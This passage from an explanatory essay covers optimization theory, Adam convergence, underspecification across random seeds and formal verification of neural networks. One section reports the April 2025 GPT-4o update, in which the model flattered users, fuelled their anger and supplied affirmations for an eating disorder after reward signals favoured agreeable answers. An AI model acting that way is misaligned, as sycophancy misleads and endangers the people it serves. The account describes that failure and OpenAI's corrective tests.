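The second term changes sign with every swing and produces the oscillation. The third term, which the classical analysis leaves out, contains $x^2$, so it always has the same sign, and following it downhill reduces the sharpness. Large swings therefore push the weights towards flatter regions until the sharpness is back below $2/\eta$, and then the swings shrink.

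A loss with two weights, $a$ and $x$, shows the effect: $\tfrac12 a x^2$. Its curvature in the $x$ direction is $a$. Starting from $x=1$ and $a=22$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the swings in $x$ grow from 1 to 3.3 over nine steps, while $a$ falls to 19.8, just under the limit of 20. From the tenth step, the swings get smaller. If the curvature had stayed at 22, $x$ would have reached 38 after 20 steps.

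Cohen, Damian and colleagues average out the swings and derive an equation for the path of the centre, called a central flow. They find the size of the swings by requiring that the sharpness stay at $2/\eta$. The derivation is informal, so it guarantees nothing, but in tests on several practical architectures the predicted paths stayed close to the real ones over long stretches of training. Rigorous proofs exist for simpler cases. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function that behaves this way and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness close to $2/\eta$.

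Nobody knows why the sharpness keeps rising. Both sets of experiments also used the exact gradient. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value that anyone can compute from the hyperparameters, although larger steps and smaller batches lead to flatter regions.

### The case of Adam

Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, has a stranger history with proofs. Like AdamW, it divides the average gradient $m_t$ by $\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ averages the squared gradient. Two hyperparameters, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, set how slowly old gradients $g_t$ fade from these averages:

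$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014 with a proof that, on convex problems, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that the proof wrongly assumed the effective step size never grows. It can grow when the contribution of a large past gradient to $v_t$, the running average of squared gradients, decays.

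Their counterexample has one weight, confined to the range from −1 to 1, and batches whose gradients repeat the pattern 3, −1, −1. The gradients add up to 1 per cycle, so the best weight is −1. Plain gradient descent reaches it by moving 3 units left and 2 units right in each cycle. Adam with $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.1$ divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v_t}$, which shrinks the large gradient far more than the small ones. Once the averages have settled, Adam moves 1.05 units left and then 0.76 and 0.97 units right, so it drifts to +1, the worst point in the range.

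Such a low $\beta_2$ would be an odd choice, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. Adam's default settings, 0.9 and 0.999, satisfy that inequality, and so do the settings used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, 0.9 and 0.95. Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected optimizer, AMSGrad, whose denominator uses the largest $v_t$ so far, but most engineers kept using Adam. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, reported an error in the proof for AMSGrad and repaired it.

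Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, point out that Reddi and colleagues picked the problem after fixing the settings, whereas engineers tune the settings to a problem they already have. They proved that for a given class of smooth problems, Adam converges if $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$ and $\beta_2$ is above a threshold, and that it can diverge to infinity in a region of low $\beta_2$. Convergence here usually means reaching a neighbourhood of the points with zero gradient. This neighbourhood shrinks as $\beta_2$ approaches 1. Adam reaches such a point exactly only if the gradient of every batch is zero there.

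The threshold rises with the number of batches $n$, so smaller batches need a higher $\beta_2$. Experiments show the same pattern. In one that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best $\beta_2$ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 with 64 sequences per batch and 0.95 with 2,048 or more. But the proof is unlikely to cover the settings people use, because it requires $1-\beta_2$ to be at most a constant times $1/n^5$. For 1,000 batches, that limit is $10^{-15}$ times the constant, while the default $1-\beta_2$ is 0.001. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the fifth power is necessary.

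Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, strengthened the negative result by proving that every fixed pair of settings fails on some problem with gradients between 1 and 3 in size. They extended this to AdamW and Muon. Their gradients repeat the pattern $2+\delta$, −1, −1, with $\delta$ chosen to suit the settings. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' convergence theorem, because the problem is again chosen after the settings. The failure can also be slight, since the average loss ends up only $2\delta/3$ above the best possible and $\delta$ may have to be very small. For one family of simple quadratic problems, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, showed that Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed.

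Other theorists have been relaxing the assumptions one at a time. Li, Jadbabaie and Rakhlin (2023), in *Convergence of Adam Under Relaxed Assumptions*, dropped the assumption of a fixed limit on the gradient, and *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) allows noisier gradients. Both papers still assume a form of smoothness, which fails for networks whose unit functions have sharp corners. Liu (2026), in *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved the first rate for the original Adam without smoothness. The guaranteed bound falls as $T^{-2/13}$ in the number of steps $T$, so halving it takes about 90 times as many steps. The proof also requires multiplying the learning rate by a new random number at every step, which engineers don't do, and Liu writes that nobody yet knows how to prove a rate for an ordinary schedule.

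Engineers trust Adam because it has worked in a great many runs. The theory has mostly followed their practice, although it yields a useful recommendation to raise $\beta_2$ for small batches.

### How much computation training takes

For gradient descent on smooth losses, the number of steps in the theorem is close to the best possible. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) shows that on some smooth losses, every deterministic method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to reach a gradient of size $\epsilon$. A gradient ten times smaller then takes a hundred times as many steps, whereas for convex losses a faster variant of gradient descent needs little more than ten times as many. For noisy gradients, *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves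 a minimum proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, or ten thousand times as many gradient estimates, which stochastic gradient descent achieves. These lower bounds concern losses built to be difficult, and they count the steps to a small gradient, where the loss may still be high. Developers instead use fitted scaling laws to budget for training.

Finding weights that fit the data can be much harder. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights classify a given training set perfectly is NP-complete. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Blum and Rivest translated a known combinatorial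 puzzle into training examples, so a program that could always train the network quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

The theorem concerns the hardest training sets, which encode puzzles that photographs of digits don't. It also assumes a network of fixed size, but an engineer can use a bigger network if the first one doesn't fit the data. The network with $2n+d$ weights that fits any labels on $n$ examples is easy to construct. A program sorts the examples along a line and then solves $n$ simple equations in turn. This network only memorises the examples, so fitting them quickly doesn't make learning easy.

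A bigger network is no help with parity. Suppose each input is a random list of $d$ bits, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether a secret subset of the bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With squared error, the gradient for a weight $\theta$ of the network $f$ depends on the secret only through the average of $y\,\partial f/\partial\theta$ over all inputs. There are $2^d$ possible subsets, and their labels are uncorrelated with one another. It follows that

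$$\frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{\text{subsets}}\Big(\mathbb E\Big[y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big]\Big)^2=\frac{1}{2^d}\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The useful part of the gradient is therefore typically smaller than the derivative by a factor of $\sqrt{2^d}$, or about a billion for 60 bits. The random error in a batch average shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so the engineer would need something like $10^{18}$ examples per step to tell which direction to step. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah made this argument in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). Ordinary linear algebra recovers the secret subset from about 70 examples, so the problem itself is not hard.

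Unlike parity, natural data evidently contain simple features that each help predict the label. A horizontal stroke at the top of an image makes a 7 more likely than a 6, so a network that detects only the stroke already has a lower loss, and gradient descent improves it from there. In parity, no single bit, and no group of bits that omits part of the secret subset, gives any information about the label. This difference plausibly explains why training succeeds on images and text, but nobody has a theorem that predicts how much computation a network will need to learn a real dataset.

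### How complicated the learned function is

A popular hypothesis is that trained networks do well on new data because training favours simple functions. Wilson's polynomial has this bias built in through a penalty on higher powers. Gradient descent has no such explicit penalty, but theorists can prove that a bias still appears in some models.

Linear models are the clearest case where we can prove which solution gradient descent reaches. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. Any weights with $\theta_1+2\theta_2=5$ fit it, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero moves only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). It ends at (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The same argument works for any number of weights and examples.

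Adding a layer produces another kind of bias. Simon and colleagues count networks without non-linear functions among the few settings that theorists can solve completely. In the smallest one, the model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the data call for their product $p$ to equal $s$. If the weights start out equal and the steps are tiny, the product grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p\,(s-p)$$

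From a starting value of 0.001, the product takes 3.5 units of time to get halfway to a strong target of 1, and 23 units to get halfway to a weak target of 0.1. In a larger network of this kind, under suitable starting conditions, each pattern in the data follows its own copy of the equation. The network therefore learns the strong patterns first, and stopping early yields a function made of only a few of them. Theorists have also proved that very wide networks whose weights barely move during training fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, at least for well-behaved inputs.

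No one has proved that training favours simple functions in transformers of realistic size, and even if it does, it could still find complicated ones. Most random assignments of ten labels to 50,000 images take about 166,000 bits to write down. The networks in the random-label experiment learned nearly all of the labels, so the functions they computed must have been about that complicated.

It is also unclear what "simple" should mean. Researchers have measured simplicity by the size of the weights, but in a network whose units pass positive sums through unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function the same. For a unit with one weight of 1 on each side, this raises the sum of squares from 2 to 100.01. It can also change the sharpness. Counting the bits in the shortest program that computes the function avoids this problem,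 but no algorithm can find that length in general, and it depends on the programming language. Compressing a network gives only an upper limit on the length.

The measures can also give different results for the same function. Parity over all the bits can be computed by a very short program, but it is as complex as a function can be when measured by how often flipping one input bit changes the output, because every flip does. Gradient descent fails on parity, so at least in this case its bias is closer to this sensitivity measure than to program length. Unless researchers fix a measure before they look at the trained network, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because they can nearly always find some measure by which the function is simple.

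## Why networks with equal scores can behave differently

Even if training favours simple functions, several equally simple rules may fit the same data. Suppose a program has to tell handwritten 1s from 0s, and in every image collected the 1s are in black ink and the 0s in blue. A rule based on shape and a rule based on ink colour both classify all the training and test images correctly, but they give opposite answers for a 1 in blue ink.

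A linear model with two weights shows how the seed can determine which of these rules is learned. One input is +1 for the shape of a 1 and −1 for the shape of a 0. The other is +1 for black ink and −1 for blue. The model outputs $\theta_1\cdot\text{shape}+\theta_2\cdot\text{ink}$, and the targets are +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. Because the two inputs are always equal in the training set, both weights have the same gradient at every step. With squared error, training moves them by equal amounts until they add up to 1, so the difference between them keeps the initial value set by the seed.

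A seed that starts the weights at (0.3, −0.1) leads to final weights of (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts them at (−0.2, 0.1) leads to (0.35, 0.65). For a 1 in blue ink, the first model outputs 0.4, which is correct, and the second outputs −0.3, which is wrong. The first model classifies every digit in the "wrong" ink correctly, and the second misclassifies them all. The two models would still have equal scores after a million more test images from the same collection.

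### What counts as underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. More exactly, let $R(f)$ be the expected error of a network $f$ on such data and $R_{\min}$ the lowest error within reach. The procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks with

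$$R(f)\le R_{\min}+\epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Two networks that each classify 99% of ordinary inputs correctly can disagree on at most 2% of them, because they agree whenever both are right. On other kinds of input, nothing limits how often they disagree.

Models other than neural networks can also score equally well on the same data and behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an infectious period of $D$ days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day with either $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ or $\beta=1.2$ and $D=1$, but at the peak 30% of the population is infected in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

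An overfitted network does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, so a test set exposes the problem. Underspecified training produces networks that all do well on the test set, but distribution shift may reveal existing differences between them.

A shift can also cause failures unrelated to underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the rest of the image might lack, so a network would have to use them to get the best possible test score. Retraining with a new seed would reproduce this flaw, whereas a flaw caused by underspecification appears with some seeds and not others.

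Differences between scores can also be noise from the choice of test items. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences by estimating how much true accuracy varies between runs.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a specific task. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each. For the smaller BERT, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the true error was 0.21, so real differences between the fine-tuned models made up about 7% of the variance in test error. For the larger BERT, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so real differences made up 86%.

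Scores can vary between runs by more than the error bar people usually report. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points, but changing only the fine-tuning seed caused variation about twice as large.

### Retraining and stress tests

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly with different random seeds and checked that the standard test scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. They looked at how widely the stress scores varied, whether the standard score predicted them, and whether chance could explain the differences.

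For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million other images. The stress tests included heavily distorted versions of the standard test images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies, in percent:

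| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on standard ones. If their scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on standard images did not reliably predict accuracy on distorted ones. BiT handled distortion much better on average, but the accuracy of its copies still varied widely on images with altered contrast.

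The copies of ResNet-50 varied little in accuracy on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different answers for 51% of its photographs on average, compared with 16% of the standard images. Some disagreement is expected, because the copies were wrong on about three quarters of the ObjectNet photographs and two copies can give different wrong answers. But the differences in ObjectNet accuracy were larger than randomly scattered errors would produce (p = 0.002), while those on the standard images were not (p = 0.20).

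D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The stress test used sentences in which grammar and context settle the answer, but a network might instead guess from the gender balance of a profession. The correlation between each network's gender preferences and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a network did not need a strong stereotype to score well.

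The medical evidence is weaker. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin classifier seemed to vary systematically on one of four skin types examined (p = 0.03). Across four such tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

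### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an even larger spread. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times, on the same examples, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

A network can do well on this task with a shortcut, which is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The shortcut fails for "The pilot thanked the nurse" and "The nurse thanked the pilot". McCoy and colleagues tested the copies on sentences built to expose it, where guessing would score 50%:

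| Sentences | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the standard test, pairs of copies gave the same answer 93% of the time on average, but on swapped sentences, one copy was always wrong and another was right two thirds of the time. Every copy failed on passives, so trying more seeds probably would not have fixed that problem.

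McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that fit the training data equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work supporting this, which found that the copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate basins, or low regions of the loss.

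Choosing the copy with the best standard score would hardly have helped to avoid the shortcut. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five versions of BERT, the rank correlation between the standard score and the score on the shortcut sentences was 0.07. The seed used to train BERT itself also affected the results. The correlation was about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors, so the standard score does help predict some kinds of behaviour.

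### Newer and larger language models

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the example of shape and ink. They trained small transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a cruder rule based on word order, which moves the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn that can sing does move", which the cruder rule turns into "Can my unicorn that sing does move?".

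Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained each configuration with 80 different seeds. With three layers, most networks scored around 70% on the sentences where the rules give different answers, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but the seed still determined which one. Even when all the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, some networks learned the cruder one.

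They also replaced the top layers of pretrained language models with random weights and trained the models further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new data, the 80 versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to produce answers in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The training loss showed no such split. Versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters did not split on the same data. These runs shared most of their starting weights and mainly tested whether the models could follow an answer format, so they are only indirect evidence about training large models from scratch.

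Such splits can make progress look abrupt when researchers train one model of each size. Suppose 30% of seeds learn a skill at one size and 70% at the next. With one run at each size, the smaller model will fail and the larger one succeed 49% of the time, although the chance of success rose gradually.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined complete training runs for models of five sizes, with ten seeds per size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models of each size learned to do it, though at different points in training.

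A skill appeared when the network's attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, began to focus on the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a skill appeared into the same network from just before. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the lack of these patterns had held the skill back. Larger models learned such patterns earlier and more reliably, so scale can remove some differences between seeds.

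There is little evidence about the largest models because repeating their training is so expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds even when they only fine-tune a large model.

### Do similar representations mean similar behaviour?

Other findings suggest that the seed matters less than these experiments imply. Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, which are the internal values they use to encode an input. Simon and colleagues cite such universal patterns as evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models of text, images and other data are all converging on the same representations.

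*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained language models of up to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each of five sizes.

They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover information such as parts of speech, names and topics from the models' internal values. The probes did about equally well whatever the seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports an "astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four small models, although its researchers studied only one of them closely.

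PolyPythias models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two outlying runs, but they agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. The models are small and often have to guess, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

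The example of shape and ink shows why similar representations are not enough. Both models receive exactly the same two values and differ only in how they weigh them. In general, if two networks compute the same internal values $h(x)$ and their output weights differ by $v$, their outputs differ by

$$v\cdot h(x)$$

This can be zero for every familiar input and large for an unusual one. In the example, $v$ is (0.35, −0.35), which gives zero when shape and ink agree and 0.7 for a 1 in blue ink. Similarity measures can also fail to detect differences in the representations themselves. If one input in 1,000 is unusual, a complete mismatch on those inputs barely changes an average over all inputs.

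*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared PolyPythias models on common and rare words, using five seeds at each model size. It measured how far apart the models' next-token probabilities were. Early in training, all the models learned how common each word is, and their predictions became more alike. When the models began to use context, their predictions moved apart, even though every model was still improving. The larger models later became more alike again, but the smallest hardly did.

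After training, models with different seeds made similar predictions on common words but differed more on rare words than they had before training. Untrained models agree closely because they give every token nearly the same probability, so this increase is less worrying than it sounds. The result is direct evidence that models can converge on common cases and diverge on rare ones, although a rare word is not the same thing as an unusual situation. Larger models converged more, so the gap may be smaller in today's largest systems, but these experiments stopped at 410 million parameters.

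Examining a network's representations closely may still reveal which rule it follows. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, across many small models, attention patterns on familiar sentences predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar ones. The researchers had to look for particular patterns, because finding that the models were broadly similar would not have been enough.

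### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers of commercial systems also choose between versions by their scores, and a version can pass every test while behaving badly in ways nobody measured. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

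OpenAI had trained the model to produce responses that scored highly on a combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

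Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and a comparison with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable measurements and released the update.

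According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

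This was only partly a case of underspecification. The offline tests could not distinguish a sycophantic model from a better-behaved one with the same scores. But the user ratings and comparisons probably favoured sycophancy, much as training rewarded a network for using the doctors' ink marks. Retraining with other seeds might therefore have produced another sycophantic model, and adding users to the comparison would only have confirmed that people liked it.

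OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user comparisons looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try certain models early, since a sycophancy test would not detect other problems that nobody had thought to measure.

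## What can be guaranteed about behaviour

A model that passes OpenAI's new sycophancy tests could still flatter a user. A guarantee needs a precise specification of acceptable behaviour, a stated set of inputs, and either a proof that covers all of those inputs or a limit on the probability of failure.

### Never on these inputs, or rarely on inputs like these

Let $f(x)$ be a network's output on an input $x$, and let $S(x)$ be the outputs that the specification allows for that input. One kind of guarantee covers every input in a set $X$:

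$$f(x)\in S(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

Another kind limits how often the network fails on inputs drawn at random from a distribution $D$:

$$P_{x\sim D}\big(f(x)\notin S(x)\big)\le p$$

The hospital wants small changes to an image never to alter a diagnosis. For one particular scan, $X$ could contain every image that differs from it by at most two brightness levels per pixel, and $S(x)$ would contain only the original diagnosis. A single counterexample in $X$ refutes the first guarantee.

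The second guarantee can hold despite many counterexamples, as long as they are rare in $D$. If a bank's digit reader misreads one cheque in ten million, its failure rate is excellent, but a forger who learns what those cheques have in common can produce as many of them as he likes. The bound on average accuracy from a held-out test set is also of this second kind.

### Bounds from failure-free tests

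Suppose a tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from $D$ and the network handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a network passes 10,000 independent tests drawn at random from the conditions it will be used in, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is just under 3 in 10,000. A network with that failure rate would still fail about 300 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of about 1.2% for 10,000 tests without a failure, because it doesn't use the fact that results vary little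 when failures are rare.

A low failure rate per action can also add up over a long task. If an AI agent fails on 3 in 10,000 actions and the failures are independent, a task with 1,000 actions has a 26% chance of at least one failure.

The calculation applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model fails only on an unusual kind of request that makes up one in 100,000 uses. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million uses contain about ten. The bound is still correct, because it allows for a failure rate that low. But if users learn that these requests trigger the failure and start sending them deliberately, the distribution of requests changes and the bound no longer applies. The tests must also exclude prompts that the developer used to improve the model.

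### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification on every input in a set. It works best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), the kind of unit in the digit reader's middle layer.

Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

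The specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample and tries to prove that none exists.

The verifier can start by calculating the range of each unit. Both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't settle the question because 2 is above 1.5. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive or zero, the second unit outputs zero and $y=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs zero and $y=-x$, which is at most 1. The property therefore holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the specification had said that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, the verifier would have found a counterexample such as $x=1$, which anyone can check by running the network.

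Each case fixes which units are on and which are off. This makes the network linear, so standard algorithms can solve the problem quickly. But $n$ units can require up to $2^n$ cases, which for the digit reader's 100 hidden units is up to about $10^{30}$.

Verifiers avoid many of these splits by using straight lines as limits. If a unit's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

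$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

In the example, this gives $h_1\le(x+1)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds gives $y\le 1$, which proves the property without splitting. The simple ranges failed because they allowed both units to be at their maximum at once, although no single $x$ maximises both.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made verification practical for somewhat larger networks. Its algorithm first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU rule. It then repairs the units that break the rule one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only when necessary. The algorithm was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about $10^{90}$ combinations of cases to check without such a method. Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden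 units.

The ACAS Xu networks take the speed and course of two aircraft as input and output advice for the pilot to turn or carry on. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

They also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, like the training problem of Blum and Rivest. The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The unit

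$$\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit per condition, the units' outputs add up to zero exactly when the inputs solve the whole puzzle. Extra units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A program that could always quickly decide whether the sum can reach zero could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly. As with Blum and Rivest's theorem, this concerns the hardest cases, and the collision-avoidance networks turned out to be manageable.

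### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest one, in which 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 problems on 553 networks. These are some of the tasks:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove or refute |
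|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with simulated dynamics | 275 | The drone's motion is stable in a range of states |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class is the same throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of speed and position |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
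| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | Predictions break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same under small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The size of a network doesn't by itself determine how hard it is to verify. When only one pixel of the input can vary, many units in a large network may stay on or stay off for every allowed input, which leaves few cases to split. A listed verification task may also remain unsolved, because a tool can run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

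One set of results in the report shows how far proofs reach for image classifiers. The researcher who proposed it trained networks specifically to be easy to verify. He then gave α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Images and network | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Proved correct despite changes | Ran out of time |
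|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider network was more accurate on ordinary images, but the tool produced fewer proofs for it. It may be just as robust as the narrower one, because the number of timeouts rose by more than the number of proofs fell. Networks trained to withstand changes of 8/255 were much less accurate on unaltered images, so an engineer may have to give up accuracy to get a stronger guarantee.

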